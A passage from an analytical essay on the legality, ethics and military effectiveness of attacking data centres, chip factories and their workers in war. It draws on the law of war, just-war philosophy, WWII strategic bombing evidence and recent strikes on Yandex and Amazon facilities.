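On a narrower reading, adjusting the system so that it can sort tonight's target list is part of tonight's attack, but releasing a general update that an army will use next month is design work, and the engineer stays protected while doing it. The same engineer might do both in a week, and an enemy would seldom know which was happening.

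The American approach is less predictable. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's criteria with the US Law of War Manual, which has no fixed test and weighs several factors, including how important the work is to the war effort and whether it is traditionally a military activity. The manual still does not treat work in arms factories far from the fighting as direct participation in hostilities, so the chip engineer would keep civilian protection from attack. The targeting engineer might lose it, since choosing what to bomb is clearly a traditional military activity.

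*In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns technology companies that an aggressive enemy could treat refining AI models that identify military targets as direct participation in hostilities. It advises companies to train staff to be careful in their public statements. That may keep an enemy from mistaking staff for direct participants, but a boastful post does not make a payroll clerk one, because the test concerns what people do.

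Iran's Revolutionary Guards did not distinguish between employees when they threatened American technology companies in March 2026. They called the firms the "main element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to Völkerrechtsblog, and told employees to evacuate and people living within a kilometre to seek safety. The accusation might be true of a few engineers at a few of the companies, but the threat also covered everyone else's workplaces. A warning is a proper precaution before attacking a lawful target, but people who ignore it remain civilians.

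### How much a worker's death counts

The ICRC counts workers' deaths as civilian harm, even the death of a civilian driver taking ammunition to a port. The truck is a lawful target, but an attacker must take the driver's probable death into account.

The United States took a different view in June 2015, when the Defense Department published the first edition of its manual. The manual said that expected harm to workers who knowingly entered a military objective, such as munitions workers, would not make an attack disproportionate. It "deemed" them "to have assumed the risk of incidental harm from military operations". This came close to Spaight's position. The manual did not call the workers fighters, but it allowed an attacker to leave their deaths out of the proportionality calculation.

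Marty Lederman, an American law professor, called the idea indefensible, and experts at an ICRC meeting in June 2016 disagreed with it. Jennifer O'Connor, the department's general counsel, proposed a compromise in a speech that November. Attackers would have to count the workers, but commanders could consider in their assessment that the workers had chosen to support military operations at the target. Janina Dill objected that a civilian either counts as one civilian or is a lawful target. Hathaway, Lederman and Schmitt traced the idea to a single sentence in an older commentary on the Protocol, which cited no state practice for it (Just Security).

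The December 2016 edition dropped the 2015 rule. Under the new text, attackers "must consider such workers" and take feasible precautions to spare them. O'Connor's compromise does not appear in the main text, but a long footnote quotes the sentence it seems to have come from. Just Security's *Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality in the December 2016 Revision*, by Lederman, welcomed the change and criticised what was left. Defense Department officials said in a briefing that readers should not take the footnotes as the department's view of the law. The manual itself did not include this warning, and a military lawyer using the 2016 edition could still have concluded that a worker's death weighs less than that of a civilian living nearby.

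The department updated the manual again in July 2023, changing its guidance on how attackers should assess information and verify targets, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. Earlier editions denied that customary law presumes people to be civilians, but the manual now presumes that people as well as objects are protected. This helps an engineer whose work an enemy cannot identify, but it does not settle how much the death of a known factory worker counts.

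The argument from assumed risk is weak for compute staff, because people cannot accept a risk they do not know about. A munitions worker knows what the plant makes, but a technician replacing a server may have no idea that an army uses it. A chip engineer may see a customer's name on an order without learning where the finished part will go.

### Forty people or five hundred

A data centre needs few people to run it. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated in 2017 that a typical large one supported 157 local jobs while operating and 1,688 during construction. Chip factories need far more people to run them. TSMC said in 2024 that its first three factories in Arizona would directly employ about 6,000 people, or roughly 2,000 each. The much older plant in Bryansk had almost as many workers as one of these factories.

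If about a quarter of the staff are on site at any time, a missile puts around 40 workers at risk in a data centre and around 500 in a new chip factory. An attacker who wrongly counted each worker as half a civilian would undercount expected deaths by up to 20 at the data centre and 250 at the factory. The old argument about munitions workers therefore matters much more for TSMC than for Amazon. Few strikes would kill everyone on site, though. Ukraine's missiles killed six or seven people at Bryansk.

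The staff of a data centre are easier to spare than those of a chip factory. A data centre's machines can run for hours with almost nobody in the building, so an attacker can warn the staff to leave. Chip factories are staffed day and night, so an attacker cannot strike when one is empty. Evacuating a factory means getting hundreds of people out of sealed rooms and shutting off dangerous gases, which takes longer than the warning time before a missile hits. A shelter can help, as it did at Voronezh.

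Attacking a data centre puts the most people at risk before the centre opens, when there may be ten times as many people on site as there will be later. An attacker at that stage would also need good evidence that an army was going to use it.

### The Iranian nuclear scientists

Israel tested the limits of civilian protection when it attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Its armed forces announced that they had killed nine senior nuclear scientists and experts. A week later, NDTV's *How Israel Is Targetting Key Iranian Nuclear Scientists* (2025) reported at least 14 deaths and noted that Israel had, unusually, claimed responsibility openly. Many of the scientists reportedly died at home.

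The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Operation “Rising Lion”* (2026) sets out Israel's legal case. Some of the dead were members of the armed forces, whom an enemy may attack at any time whatever their job. The others worked for SPND, a research organisation of Iran's defence ministry, and Israel had to show that they were taking a direct part in hostilities. Israel's foreign ministry said they had "exceptional, necessary expertise", were developing and assembling nuclear weapons for use against Israel, and were working towards a "pivotal effect" on the outcome of the conflict.

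That wording closely follows a footnote in the 2009 guidance. The ICRC's experts generally regarded civilian scientists as protected, but some had doubts about extreme cases in which one person's expertise was "of very exceptional and potentially decisive value", such as the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War.

Schmitt developed the argument in Articles of War a few days after the strikes. He reasoned that possessing a nuclear weapon harms an enemy's operations even if nobody fires it, because the enemy must avoid anything that might provoke the weapon's use. He would judge causation by how critical a person's work is to the use of force, and some weapons matter far more than others. He stressed that he lacked the facts to decide the case, but on the public evidence he leaned towards thinking the attacks were lawful.

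Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, thought some workers were so important to military success that they were "civilians in name and garb only". In a 1989 memorandum, he suggested a rule of thumb: a worker is more likely to be a lawful target if the state exempts them from military service because they are more valuable in their job. Parks was thinking of leading weapons scientists, but applied literally, his rule would cover many other people. Britain kept a long list of reserved occupations in the Second World War, and Taiwan has let some conscripts with advanced degrees serve in corporate research jobs, including in the chip industry.

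Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann argued the opposite in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025). They could not confirm that the scientists belonged to the armed forces, and weapons research is indirect participation under the ICRC guidance, so they concluded that deliberately killing the civilian scientists was a war crime. In their view, the deaths could be lawful only if they were incidental to an attack on a proper target, such as a weapons laboratory. Dumont and Budelmann call the academic consensus against treating scientists as direct participants overwhelming, while Schmitt remembers a fair amount of support for the idea that some weapons are different. The ICRC's footnote falls between the two accounts.

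Three facts count against Israel. Iran had no nuclear weapon, and American intelligence agencies had assessed that March that it was not building one. Schmitt replies that likely harm is what matters in law, but several steps, including a political decision, remained before the scientists' work could lead to a bomb.

The argument also depends on when the war began, because people can take part only in hostilities that exist. The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs holds that an armed conflict with Iran had been going on for years. If the war instead began with the strikes of 13 June, the scientists could not yet have taken part in it.

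Civilians also lose protection only while they are directly participating in hostilities. Under the ICRC's reading, they regain it when they go home, so killing them in bed would have been unlawful even if their laboratory work counted as participation. Under the American manual, people who keep taking part do not regain protection between acts. The same question arises over whether Krupp's fitters could be attacked while they slept, but here it concerns only a handful of people.

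Even Schmitt would not treat someone as a target for their expertise alone. The scientist must be part of the effort to produce a weapon, and normally know it, so research that merely turns out to be useful for one does not count. This test protects an engineer who makes processors for phones and AI servers, however rare their skills, because that work is not part of a weapons programme. The lead engineer on a military targeting system is less safe. If governments come to believe that AI will decide wars, as they believed about the atomic bomb, they will be tempted to extend the exception for bomb-makers to AI engineers. Keskin Kalyon warns that a test based on critical expertise could cover almost any specialist at a company an army depends on.

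### Guns, food and chips

The legal line depends on causation, and some philosophers think it is in the wrong place. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer distinguished workers who make what soldiers need to fight from those who make what soldiers, like everyone else, need to live. In his view, workers in a tank factory are partly like soldiers, so an army may attack them when it has to, but only at work, not at home. Workers in a food factory are immune, because everyone needs food, and weapons are what make soldiers an army.

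Walzer's distinction fits the old plant at Bryansk, which mainly made parts for weapons. It fits TSMC much less well, because the engineers who make an AI processor do not decide how buyers will use it. A data centre may provide an army with both targeting software, which it needs to fight, and payroll, which any employer needs, and the same technician looks after both, perhaps in one rack.

Cécile Fabre's *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War* (2009) rejects the distinction between workers who supply weapons and workers who supply food. Soldiers need food as well as guns to kill, so she saw no reason why people who provide guns should lose their protection from attack while people who provide food keep it. She argued that liability depends on how much a person contributes to wrongful killing and how responsible they are for it. In her view, most workers contribute too little for an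 enemy to be justified in killing them, whether they make weapons or food.

Fabre's approach handles compute better because it doesn't require deciding whether a chip is more like a weapon or like food. Technicians and ordinary chip engineers are immune from attack because they could easily be replaced. But many soldiers also contribute very little, for example because they never hit anyone, and few people think this makes them immune.

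In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan argues that people become liable to attack by being morally responsible for an unjust threat. Whether they wear a uniform matters much less to him than it does in law. He argued that executives of the United Fruit Company, who helped persuade the American government to overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954, bore more responsibility for that wrong than the soldiers who carried it out. On his view, workers on the side with a just cause keep their protection even if they hack enemy networks, while hackers and targeting engineers on the unjust side could be liable.

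Under McMahan's theory, the technician could also be liable to defensive force. McMahan argued that a careful driver whose car goes out of control is liable, despite not being at fault, because driving was a choice that imposed a known risk on others. Someone who works for a cloud company with large military contracts has arguably made a similar choice. McMahan would still seldom allow anyone to kill the technician, because so little responsibility can justify only limited harm and killing one technician would achieve almost nothing. He also thought the law should keep protecting civilians on both sides, since every government believes its own cause is just.

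Seth Lazar argued in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010) that this kind of theory cannot separate soldiers from civilians in the way most people want. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable to be killed, vast numbers of civilians become targets, which is close to Douhet's conclusion. If it takes a lot, many ordinary soldiers are not liable either, and almost no war could be fought justly. In *Sparing Civilians* (2015) he defended a broad protection that does not depend on civilians being entirely innocent. He argued that killing them is worse than killing soldiers, partly because an attacker who kills a civilian runs a greater risk of killing someone who is not liable. He also thought it worse to kill people to benefit from their deaths than to remove a threat they pose. Trenchard's plan would have sought such a benefit, by using deaths to frighten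 munitions workers away from their factories.

Here is roughly how the four tests apply to the four workers. For Fabre and McMahan, the table assumes that the workers are on the side with the unjust cause:

| Worker | Walzer | Fabre | McMahan | Lazar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server technician | Immune if the site mostly serves civilians | Contribution too small | Slightly responsible at most; killing hardly ever justified | Strongly protected |
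| Chip engineer | Open to attack at work if the plant makes weapon parts; otherwise immune | Contribution too small, unless very hard to replace | More responsible if they know the chips are for weapons | Strongly protected |
| Targeting engineer | Open to attack at work | Probably liable | Probably liable | Less protected if the attacker is sure of the work |
| Cyber operator | Open to attack while operating | Liable if the operation helps to kill | Liable | Little protection |

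Lazar's point about risk seems the strongest of these arguments when applied to data centres and chip factories. To apply Fabre's or McMahan's argument, an attacker needs to know what a person contributed, and for McMahan's, also how much responsibility the person bears. An attacker usually cannot even tell which customers a server hall has.

The same ignorance undermines the best moral case for the American idea of discounting workers' deaths. If some people in a factory share responsibility for an unjust war, their deaths should arguably weigh a little less than a passing child's. But the 500 people on shift at a chip factory would include cleaners, trainees and engineers who have never handled a military order, and an attacker using a missile could not apply the discount only to those who share responsibility.

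## Whether attacks on production weaken an enemy

Every argument for attacking data centres, chip factories or the people in them depends on the assumption that lost production hurts the enemy's forces. The richest evidence comes from Germany between 1943 and 1945. Investigators for the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) followed the Allied armies into Germany, searched for company records and questioned nearly all the surviving political and military leaders. The Survey concluded that Allied air power had been decisive in Western Europe, but its findings on particular industries are much more mixed. It also warned readers not to assume that the same methods would work in other conditions.

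### Ball bearings and synthetic fuel

Tanks, aircraft and most other machines need ball bearings, and in 1943 about half of Germany's came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. On 17 August, 200 American B-17 bombers attacked the plants and 36 did not return. Output in September was 35 per cent of its earlier level. On 14 October, 228 bombers attacked again, without fighter escort for the last part of the flight. The Americans lost 62, and another 138 came home damaged. At that rate, fewer than three crews in ten would have survived four such raids, so the Americans did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

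Germany used the time to give one official unlimited priority for men and materials, spread the work over other sites, draw on large stocks and redesign equipment to take other kinds of bearing. The bombs had also damaged the factory buildings much more than the machine tools inside them. By the autumn of 1944 output had returned to its old level, despite further raids. The survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

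By contrast, the attacks on synthetic fuel sharply reduced production. Germany made fuel from coal at 13 main plants. These and three smaller plants were its only source of aviation petrol. When the raids began in May 1944, the plants were producing an average of 316,000 tons of fuel a month. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Production of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

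German engineers repaired these plants as quickly as the ones at Schweinfurt. At Leuna, the largest, several thousand men restored partial production about ten days after the first raid. But the bombers came back 21 times, and Leuna averaged only 9 per cent of its capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Keeping output that low took 6,552 bomber flights and a year of effort.

The loss of fuel hurt the German army and air force within months. Their stocks ran out after about half a year, the air force cut pilot training, and in December the army launched its last offensive in the west without enough fuel to finish it. In February and March 1945, the Germans massed 1,200 tanks to stop the Soviet army at the Vistula, but the tanks had no petrol and were overrun.

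Lord Cherwell predicted in 1942 that destroying German homes would break the nation's spirit. The city raids did lower morale. The survey's interviewers found that Germans lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and it judged that they would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender if they had been given the choice. But they lived in a police state, and most of them kept going to work. The bombing made about 7.5 million people homeless and killed at least 305,000, yet the survey concluded that the city raids before the autumn of 1944 had not substantially affected war production. Most factories stood on the edges of the cities and escaped serious damage.

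### Tooze on the Ruhr

Adam Tooze, an economic historian, thinks the survey missed an earlier success. Between March and July 1943, Bomber Command concentrated on the Ruhr, the centre of German coal and steel production. It dropped 34,000 tons of bombs there and killed about 15,000 civilians, according to HistoryNet's 2008 summary of his argument. Steel fell 400,000 tons a month short of what the war economy needed, and factories all over Germany ran out of steel parts.

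The survey found that Ruhr steel output fell by only about 10 per cent after the same raids, and that the mills lost more production to air-raid alerts than to bombs. But the survey compared output after the raids with output before them, while Tooze compares it with the growth that Germany was expecting. HistoryNet puts growth before the raids at 5.5 per cent a month, and in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) Tooze reports no sustained progress in arms output from July 1943 until February 1944. Seven more months of growth at the old rate would have left output about 45 per cent higher.

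Tooze makes the right comparison in principle, though nobody knows how long the growth would have lasted without the bombing. He also gives a reason to distrust the survey on German industry's ability to recover. One of the survey's chief informants, Karl Otto Saur, a senior official in the armaments ministry, exaggerated what the ministry had achieved.

The later rise in German arms output is difficult to reconcile with Tooze's view. Between February and July 1944 the index rose from 230 to 330, mainly because Germany poured labour, including concentration camp prisoners, and materials into making aircraft, which a crippled economy could hardly have done. Tooze replies that the British stopped bombing the Ruhr too soon. In an interview with the historian Laurence Rees, he said that the Royal Air Force had the German war economy "by the throat" by the summer of 1943, then switched to Berlin.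 Berlin was too big and too far away, and it was at the end of the chain of production, whereas the Ruhr's coal was at the beginning.

Sir Arthur Harris, who ran Bomber Command, dismissed vital industrial targets as "panacea" targets. He also could not see how well his bombing was working, because German officials discussed the steel crisis by telephone and in meetings, and the British could intercept only radio messages.

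Historians have not settled whether attacks on production weaken an enemy. Freeman, Lewin and Mason report that some writers think the heavy raids of 1943 helped the German war effort, because they let Albert Speer, the armaments minister, persuade Hitler to mobilise the economy more fully.

### O'Brien on air and sea power

The historian of strategy Phillips O'Brien argues in *How the War Was Won* (2015) that Allied air and sea power destroyed more than half of the Axis countries' equipment before it reached a battlefield. He measures each kind of attack by the share of a country's output it removed, and by that measure even famous land battles did little damage. According to the University of Glasgow's *New research reveals air and sea strategy behind victory in WWII*, the tanks Germany lost at Kursk and El Alamein together came to about 0.3 per cent of a year's arms output, and a single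 air raid could destroy almost ten times as much.

O'Brien counts losses in transit as well as in the factory, and wrote in a VoxEU column that Axis losses on the way to the front rose sharply in 1943. Such losses may help to explain why only a minority of Germany's new fighters in 1944 seem to have appeared in combat, although it accepted a record 3,375 in September. The survey could not explain the gap. It suggested that the other fighters might have crashed on delivery flights, burned on airfields or stood idle for lack of petrol and pilots, or that the production figures were false.

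Equipment is only part of an army, however. Most of the German soldiers who died in the war died fighting the Soviet Union, and O'Brien's percentages leave them out. The title of a review of the book (Harrison 2015, *World War II*) presents a choice between American planes and ships and the Russian infantry. Whichever mattered more, an attacker can do great damage to an army by destroying its equipment before soldiers use it.

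O'Brien's way of counting also makes a data centre look like a more attractive target than a chip factory, because a fire in a data centre destroys finished chips that took months to make, while bombing a factory prevents the enemy from getting new ones.

### What makes something a bottleneck

An essential industry can still be a poor target if the enemy has stocks, can use substitutes, or can repair the damage before it runs short. Schweinfurt looked like an ideal target in 1943 because the town made half of Germany's essential supply of bearings, but Germany was protected in all three ways. Fuel was a better target because Germany had little petrol in reserve, and its aviation fuel came only from plants that were too large and complex to break up and hide.

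The survey also reported that German officials worried far more about attacks on basic industries and services, such as oil, steel, power and transport, than about attacks on arms factories, because so many other industries depended on them. Its investigators thought the attack on railways and canals was decisive. Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 wagons in August 1944 to 214,000 at the start of March 1945, and without trains the coal could not reach the factories. Tooze and the survey agree that the bombers should have targeted the early stages of the supply chain.

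Repeating attacks matters as much as choosing the right target. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that no single attack permanently stopped any indispensable industry. After bombing the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt in October 1943, the Americans stayed away for four months, which gave the Germans time to recover. The synthetic-oil plant at Leuna would have recovered too if the Americans had left it alone for as long.

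That condition is easier to meet now. In the Second World War, only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, and the attackers lost 98 aircraft, each with a crew of ten, in the two big Schweinfurt raids of 1943. Long-range drones carry no crew, and a few can shut down a server hall. An attacker might therefore accept a modest result that would not have justified the losses in 1943.

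### Accidents at chip plants

No enemy has yet bombed a leading-edge chip factory, but accidents give some idea of what would happen. On 19 March 2021 plating equipment caught fire at the Naka factory of Renesas, a Japanese company that supplies chips to carmakers. *Renesas semiconductor fab returns to 88 percent capacity after fire* (Data Center Dynamics) reports that the fire lasted five and a half hours and burned 600 square metres, about 5 per cent of the clean room. The fire also damaged 23 machines, the water supply and the air conditioning.

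The small fire stopped the whole line for four weeks:

| Date in 2021 | State of the line |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Fire; production stops |
| 17 April | Production restarts |
| 27 May | Last replacement machine arrives |
| 31 May | 88 per cent of earlier capacity |
| 24 June | Full output, after 97 days |
| Third week of July | Shipments expected to be back to normal |

The later dates come from Renesas' *UPDATE 9 Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory Naka Factory Fire* (2021) and *UPDATE 10* (2021). Renesas had at first feared a longer delay. The business site Verdict reported that the company expected to replace only 11 of the 23 machines in April and might not get some of the others until after June.

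Buyers suffered because they had no chips in reserve. Carmakers were already short of chips before the fire, and Daiwa Institute of Research's *May 2021 Industrial Production* (2021) forecast that Japanese car production would recover only moderately until around July because of the fire. The fire's effect is hard to separate from that of the wider shortage, but the timing fits a four-month interruption.

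The earthquake that struck Taiwan on 21 September 1999 was a far greater disaster, killing about 2,400 people, but it did less lasting harm to chip production. The factories at Hsinchu, the centre of the industry, lost power and many delicate parts, but their buildings and most of their machines survived, and most lines were running again within a few weeks.

In both cases the outcome depended on the machines. In 1943 German machine tools often survived a raid that destroyed the roof above them, so a factory could restart in a shed. A fab's machines are more fragile, and even smoke or dirty water can ruin them. A missile that hit the clean room would therefore cause the same kind of damage as at Renesas on a much larger scale, and foreign engineers might refuse to come and repair it during a war.

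Replacing the most advanced machines would also take much longer. Leading-edge plants print their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. It ships a few dozen a year, and chipmakers normally order them a year or more ahead. A company that lost ten at once would need a sizeable share of a year's supply, and could replace them quickly only if other chipmakers gave up their places in the queue.

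Servers are easier to replace, but the wait is still long. The Russian newspaper Kommersant estimated that Yandex would need around six months to replace the equipment it lost in October, according to DIESL, at a time when hardware prices were at record highs. Some of the capacity will reportedly never be restored. Buyers outside Russia are not under the same sanctions, but they also face booked-up factories and the usual four months between fab and delivery.

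The three tests from the German case sort these targets roughly as follows:

| Target | Stocks | Substitutes | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball bearings, 1943 | Large | Other kinds of bearing | Months, with most machine tools intact |
| Synthetic fuel, 1944 | Gone in about six months | None for aircraft | Days or weeks, but the bombers returned |
| Leading-edge fab | AI chips already in use last for years | Very few other plants | A year or more if lithography machines are lost |
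| Data centre | None, because computing cannot be stored | Other data centres with room | About six months for servers |

A leading-edge fab is the hardest of the four to replace, but after losing one, an enemy army could keep using the chips it already had. An attack that disables a data centre stops its work at once, and the effect on the enemy then depends on whether that work can be moved elsewhere.

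### Six data centres and six shell plants

Suppose a country has six data centres of equal size, all fully used, and the army uses 5 per cent of their capacity. If an enemy destroys three of them and the government gives the army first call on what remains, the army loses nothing. Civilian computing falls from 95 per cent of the original capacity to 45 per cent, a cut of about 53 per cent.

If a country has six equal plants that make only shells, destroying three of them halves the army's supply of new shells, because there are no civilian customers to take the loss instead.

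| Sites destroyed | Army's loss of computing | Civilians' loss of computing | Army's loss of shells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18% | 17% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 53% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 70% | 67% |
| 5 | 0% | 88% | 83% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The attacker has to destroy all six data centres before the army runs short of computing. Spare capacity reduces civilian losses, but the attacker must still destroy all six. If the sites were only 60 per cent full and the army's share was the same, destroying three would deprive civilians of about 18 per cent of the computing they were using, and the army would lose none.

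Wartime Germany rationed in much the same way, and gave military trains priority on the railways. The synthetic fuel plants also made most of the country's nitrogen, which goes into both fertiliser and explosives. Farmers received 54 per cent of the supply in the 1943–44 crop year. The government planned to cut their share to 25 per cent the next year, but then gave them nothing so that munitions makers could carry on. But by the end of 1944 nitrogen output had fallen by nearly three-quarters, more than cutting off farmers could make up for, and factories were padding out shells with rock salt. In the six-site example civilians use 95 per cent of the supply, so it could fall much further before the army ran short.

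An attacker could also misjudge how easily a load can move between sites. The Allies never made German power stations a main target, partly because they believed that Germany could switch electricity from one region to another. The survey found that it could not, and that secret minutes recorded German officials' fear that the Allies would find out. Destroying 45 of the larger plants would have removed almost 40 per cent of the country's generating capacity. October's strikes showed the limits of cloud companies' advertised ability to switch between sites. According to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* (2026), Yandex kept stored files in four availability zones, but customers had to back up their rented virtual machines themselves. An army unit that failed to do so would be as exposed to data loss as any other customer.

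Even with good backups, the example fails for some kinds of military work.

A large training run needs very fast links between its chips, so it usually stays on one site. If the army's 5 per cent is a training run on the country's only big cluster, one accurate strike would stop it, even if five halls of ordinary servers survived. Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training, so the army would lose little work, but it would need another cluster to continue.

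Armies run secret work on separate systems with their own networks and vetted staff. If only two of the six sites are cleared for it, the army can use only those two for secret work, and the other four provide no backup. In an emergency a government can waive its rules on where secret data may go, but it cannot quickly build a secure network.

Latency, the response delay that Just Security stressed in its analysis of the Gulf strikes, is rarely decisive within one country. It matters if the surviving sites are very far away or if the enemy has cut the links to the front.

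The example can also fail because of timing. Moving a large system to another site may take minutes to days, and an attacker who strikes as an offensive begins might gain a lot from a few hours of confusion, even if the army recovers all its computing by evening.

Where none of these exceptions applies, an attack is likely to hurt civilians and barely weaken the army, which makes it hard to argue legally that the attack offers a definite military advantage.

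### O'Brien on the Yandex strikes

Two days after the third strike on Yandex, O'Brien argued in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026) that the strikes were already working. He describes the strategic effects of the strike on Vladimir as instantaneous, including its effect on information warfare, which he admits he underestimated before 2022 and now considers far more important than tanks. He also reads Russia's efforts to play down the damage as a sign that it is worried. He expects data centres to count as effective and legitimate strategic targets from now on, and thinks states will attack them even in conflicts short of war.

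He is right about the speed. A fab's customers might not notice its loss for four months, but Yandex's customers noticed on the same day. DIESL reports that the outages also reached Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, where taxi and food delivery apps failed. These effects fell on civilians, though, and most of the people affected abroad live in countries that are not at war with Ukraine.

The evidence for a military effect is much weaker. After the strikes, people claimed that Russian troll farms, offices that post propaganda under false names, had gone quiet, but Markovic (2026), in *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers*, describes those claims as disputed. Even if they are true, a troll farm needs little more than internet access and some rented servers, and could move to another provider as other Yandex customers did. Russia has tried to play down the damage, but it would do that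 whether the damage was serious or slight.

O'Brien's own book sets a higher standard by giving the share of a year's output that an attack removed. Nobody has published a comparable figure for any missiles or drones that the Yandex outage kept Russia from building, or any missions it made Russia call off. The Intercept noted the same gap for Iran's strikes on Amazon.

DIESL offers better support for his conclusion. Russian law requires companies to keep Russians' personal data inside the country, and sanctions make foreign cloud services hard to use, so a handful of Russian firms do work that other countries spread around the world. DIESL therefore considers Russia more vulnerable to this kind of attack than Ukraine. Yandex's three damaged sites account for 115 megawatts, less than 3 per cent of the 4.2 gigawatts that Russia's grid operator counts in the country's data centres. But much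 of that total is cryptocurrency mining equipment, which cannot run a bank's systems, so usable spare capacity is far smaller than the total and a longer campaign could exhaust it.

Ukraine might also gain by making Russia defend its data centres. The attacks on German aircraft factories in early 1944 failed in one sense, since Germany accepted more aircraft in March than in January. But German fighters had to come up to meet the bombers, and American escorts shot down so many that by the spring the German air force could no longer offer effective opposition. Russia's digital development minister said after the October strikes that he was working with the defence ministry on protecting Yandex, and an air-defence battery used to protect a data centre cannot also guard a refinery or a bridge elsewhere. This benefit is real, but Ukraine would get it from attacking anything that Russia felt obliged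 to defend, so it is not a reason to choose data centres in particular.

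## What the home front teaches about protecting compute supply

Governments in the Second World War expected their factories to be bombed and spent heavily on protecting them. They spread production out, moved some of it out of range or underground, defended the rest with guns and fighters, built up stocks, drilled workers, and sometimes took plants away from managers who performed badly. Most of these measures have equivalents for compute. But a data centre's work can move to another city in minutes, while a chip factory can hardly move at all, so the two need different protection.

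### Spreading production out

From 1936 the British government paid for "shadow factories", which private firms, mostly car makers such as Austin and Rover, ran for a fee. They were built mainly to add capacity for making aircraft and engines, but having a second source of supply also made losing the first less damaging. This protection depended on how the work was divided. In the first engine scheme each firm made only some of the parts, so bombing one factory could have held up all the others.

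In September 1940 German bombers wrecked Supermarine's Spitfire works at Woolston, in Southampton. The company moved production into garages, laundries and bus depots across southern England. No single raid could destroy all of these workshops, but the company now needed more supervisors, more sets of tools, and lorries to carry parts between sites.

The Soviet Union moved its industry on a much larger scale. In the second half of 1941 it sent about 1,500 industrial plants east by train, to the Volga, the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia. The tank works from Kharkiv reopened at Nizhny Tagil in the Urals. In December, about two months after the last trains left Kharkiv, it built its first 25 tanks, partly from components the workers had brought with them. Meanwhile Soviet arms output collapsed, just when the army most needed weapons.

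Nobody could move a leading-edge fab quickly during a war. One of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines weighs more than 150 tonnes and takes months to install, and the clean room around it takes years to build. A government that wants chip production in more than one place has to start building the plants in peacetime, as Britain did with the shadow factories.

By late 2026 a modest amount of chip production had moved out of Taiwan. TSMC's first factory in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since the end of 2024, and the company planned to open a second, for 3-nanometre chips, in 2027. It also makes older chips at Kumamoto in Japan and is building a plant for older processes in Dresden. TSMC said in 2022 that the first two Arizona factories would make over 600,000 wafers a year. That is less than 4 per cent of its total capacity of roughly 17 million, although it is a larger share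 of its advanced chips. The company expects Arizona eventually to hold about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below. Many of the AI chips made in Arizona have had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging, so the new factory has not yet removed the dependence on the island.

Taiwan's government has mixed feelings about TSMC building plants abroad. Officials said in late 2025 that those plants would have to stay two generations behind the company's newest process in Taiwan. Many Taiwanese think other countries might help defend Taiwan partly because they need its chips, an idea known as the silicon shield. If this is right, building plants abroad would make Taiwan a little less safe while protecting the world's supply of chips.

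Data centres are easier to disperse, but the sites must be far enough apart. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the March strikes impaired two of the three availability zones in Amazon's Emirates region and one in Bahrain, so the ordinary switch to a neighbouring zone failed. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) calls on governments to prioritise geographic dispersion. Every extra site also raises the number an attacker must destroy before an army runs short of computing.

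Gulf states and many others have made dispersion harder by requiring certain public-sector data to stay inside their borders. Abuwasel points out that the rule also reaches accountants, logistics firms and anyone else bidding for government work, so their servers end up in the same few buildings as the state's. If a strike destroys those buildings, the state and its contractors may have no copy of their data elsewhere, and sending data abroad in an emergency may be illegal.

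Estonia got round this by agreeing with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of its most important state registers in a data centre there, with legal immunity much like an embassy's. Ukraine moved its own critical systems abroad in 2022, after the invasion had begun. Russia has fewer options, because few countries would be both willing and safe hosts, but it has started to loosen its rules. A decree of 2 November 2026 allows a government commission to authorise the use of data centres abroad if the Federal Security Service agrees, as Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026) reports.

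Distance inside Russia protects less than it did in 1941. In 2023 some companies were considering moving data from the Moscow area to sites east of the Urals. In the summer of 2026 Ukrainian drones hit a Wildberries warehouse in Yekaterinburg, which is also east of the Urals.

### Bunkers, nets and guns

After British bombers attacked the rocket research station at Peenemünde in August 1943, Germany moved assembly of the V-2 missile into tunnels near Nordhausen. Allied bombing never stopped production there. Concentration camp prisoners dug the tunnels and did much of the work, and about 20,000 of the 60,000 sent to the camp died. In 1944 Germany tried to move much of its aircraft industry underground as well, but most of the space was unfinished when the war ended. The aircraft plants it had dispersed above ground depended on trains to bring their parts together, so Allied attacks on the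 railways disrupted them badly.

A data centre can go underground without such horrors. A Swedish internet company has run one in a former civil-defence shelter beneath Stockholm since 2008. The difficulty is cooling, because nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. Power lines, cooling equipment and generators therefore have some parts above ground, and an attacker who destroys those parts can shut down the servers without reaching them. Building underground also works poorly at the largest scale. UNIDIR describes big data centres as often the size of small cities, hard to hide and extremely costly to secure against physical attack.

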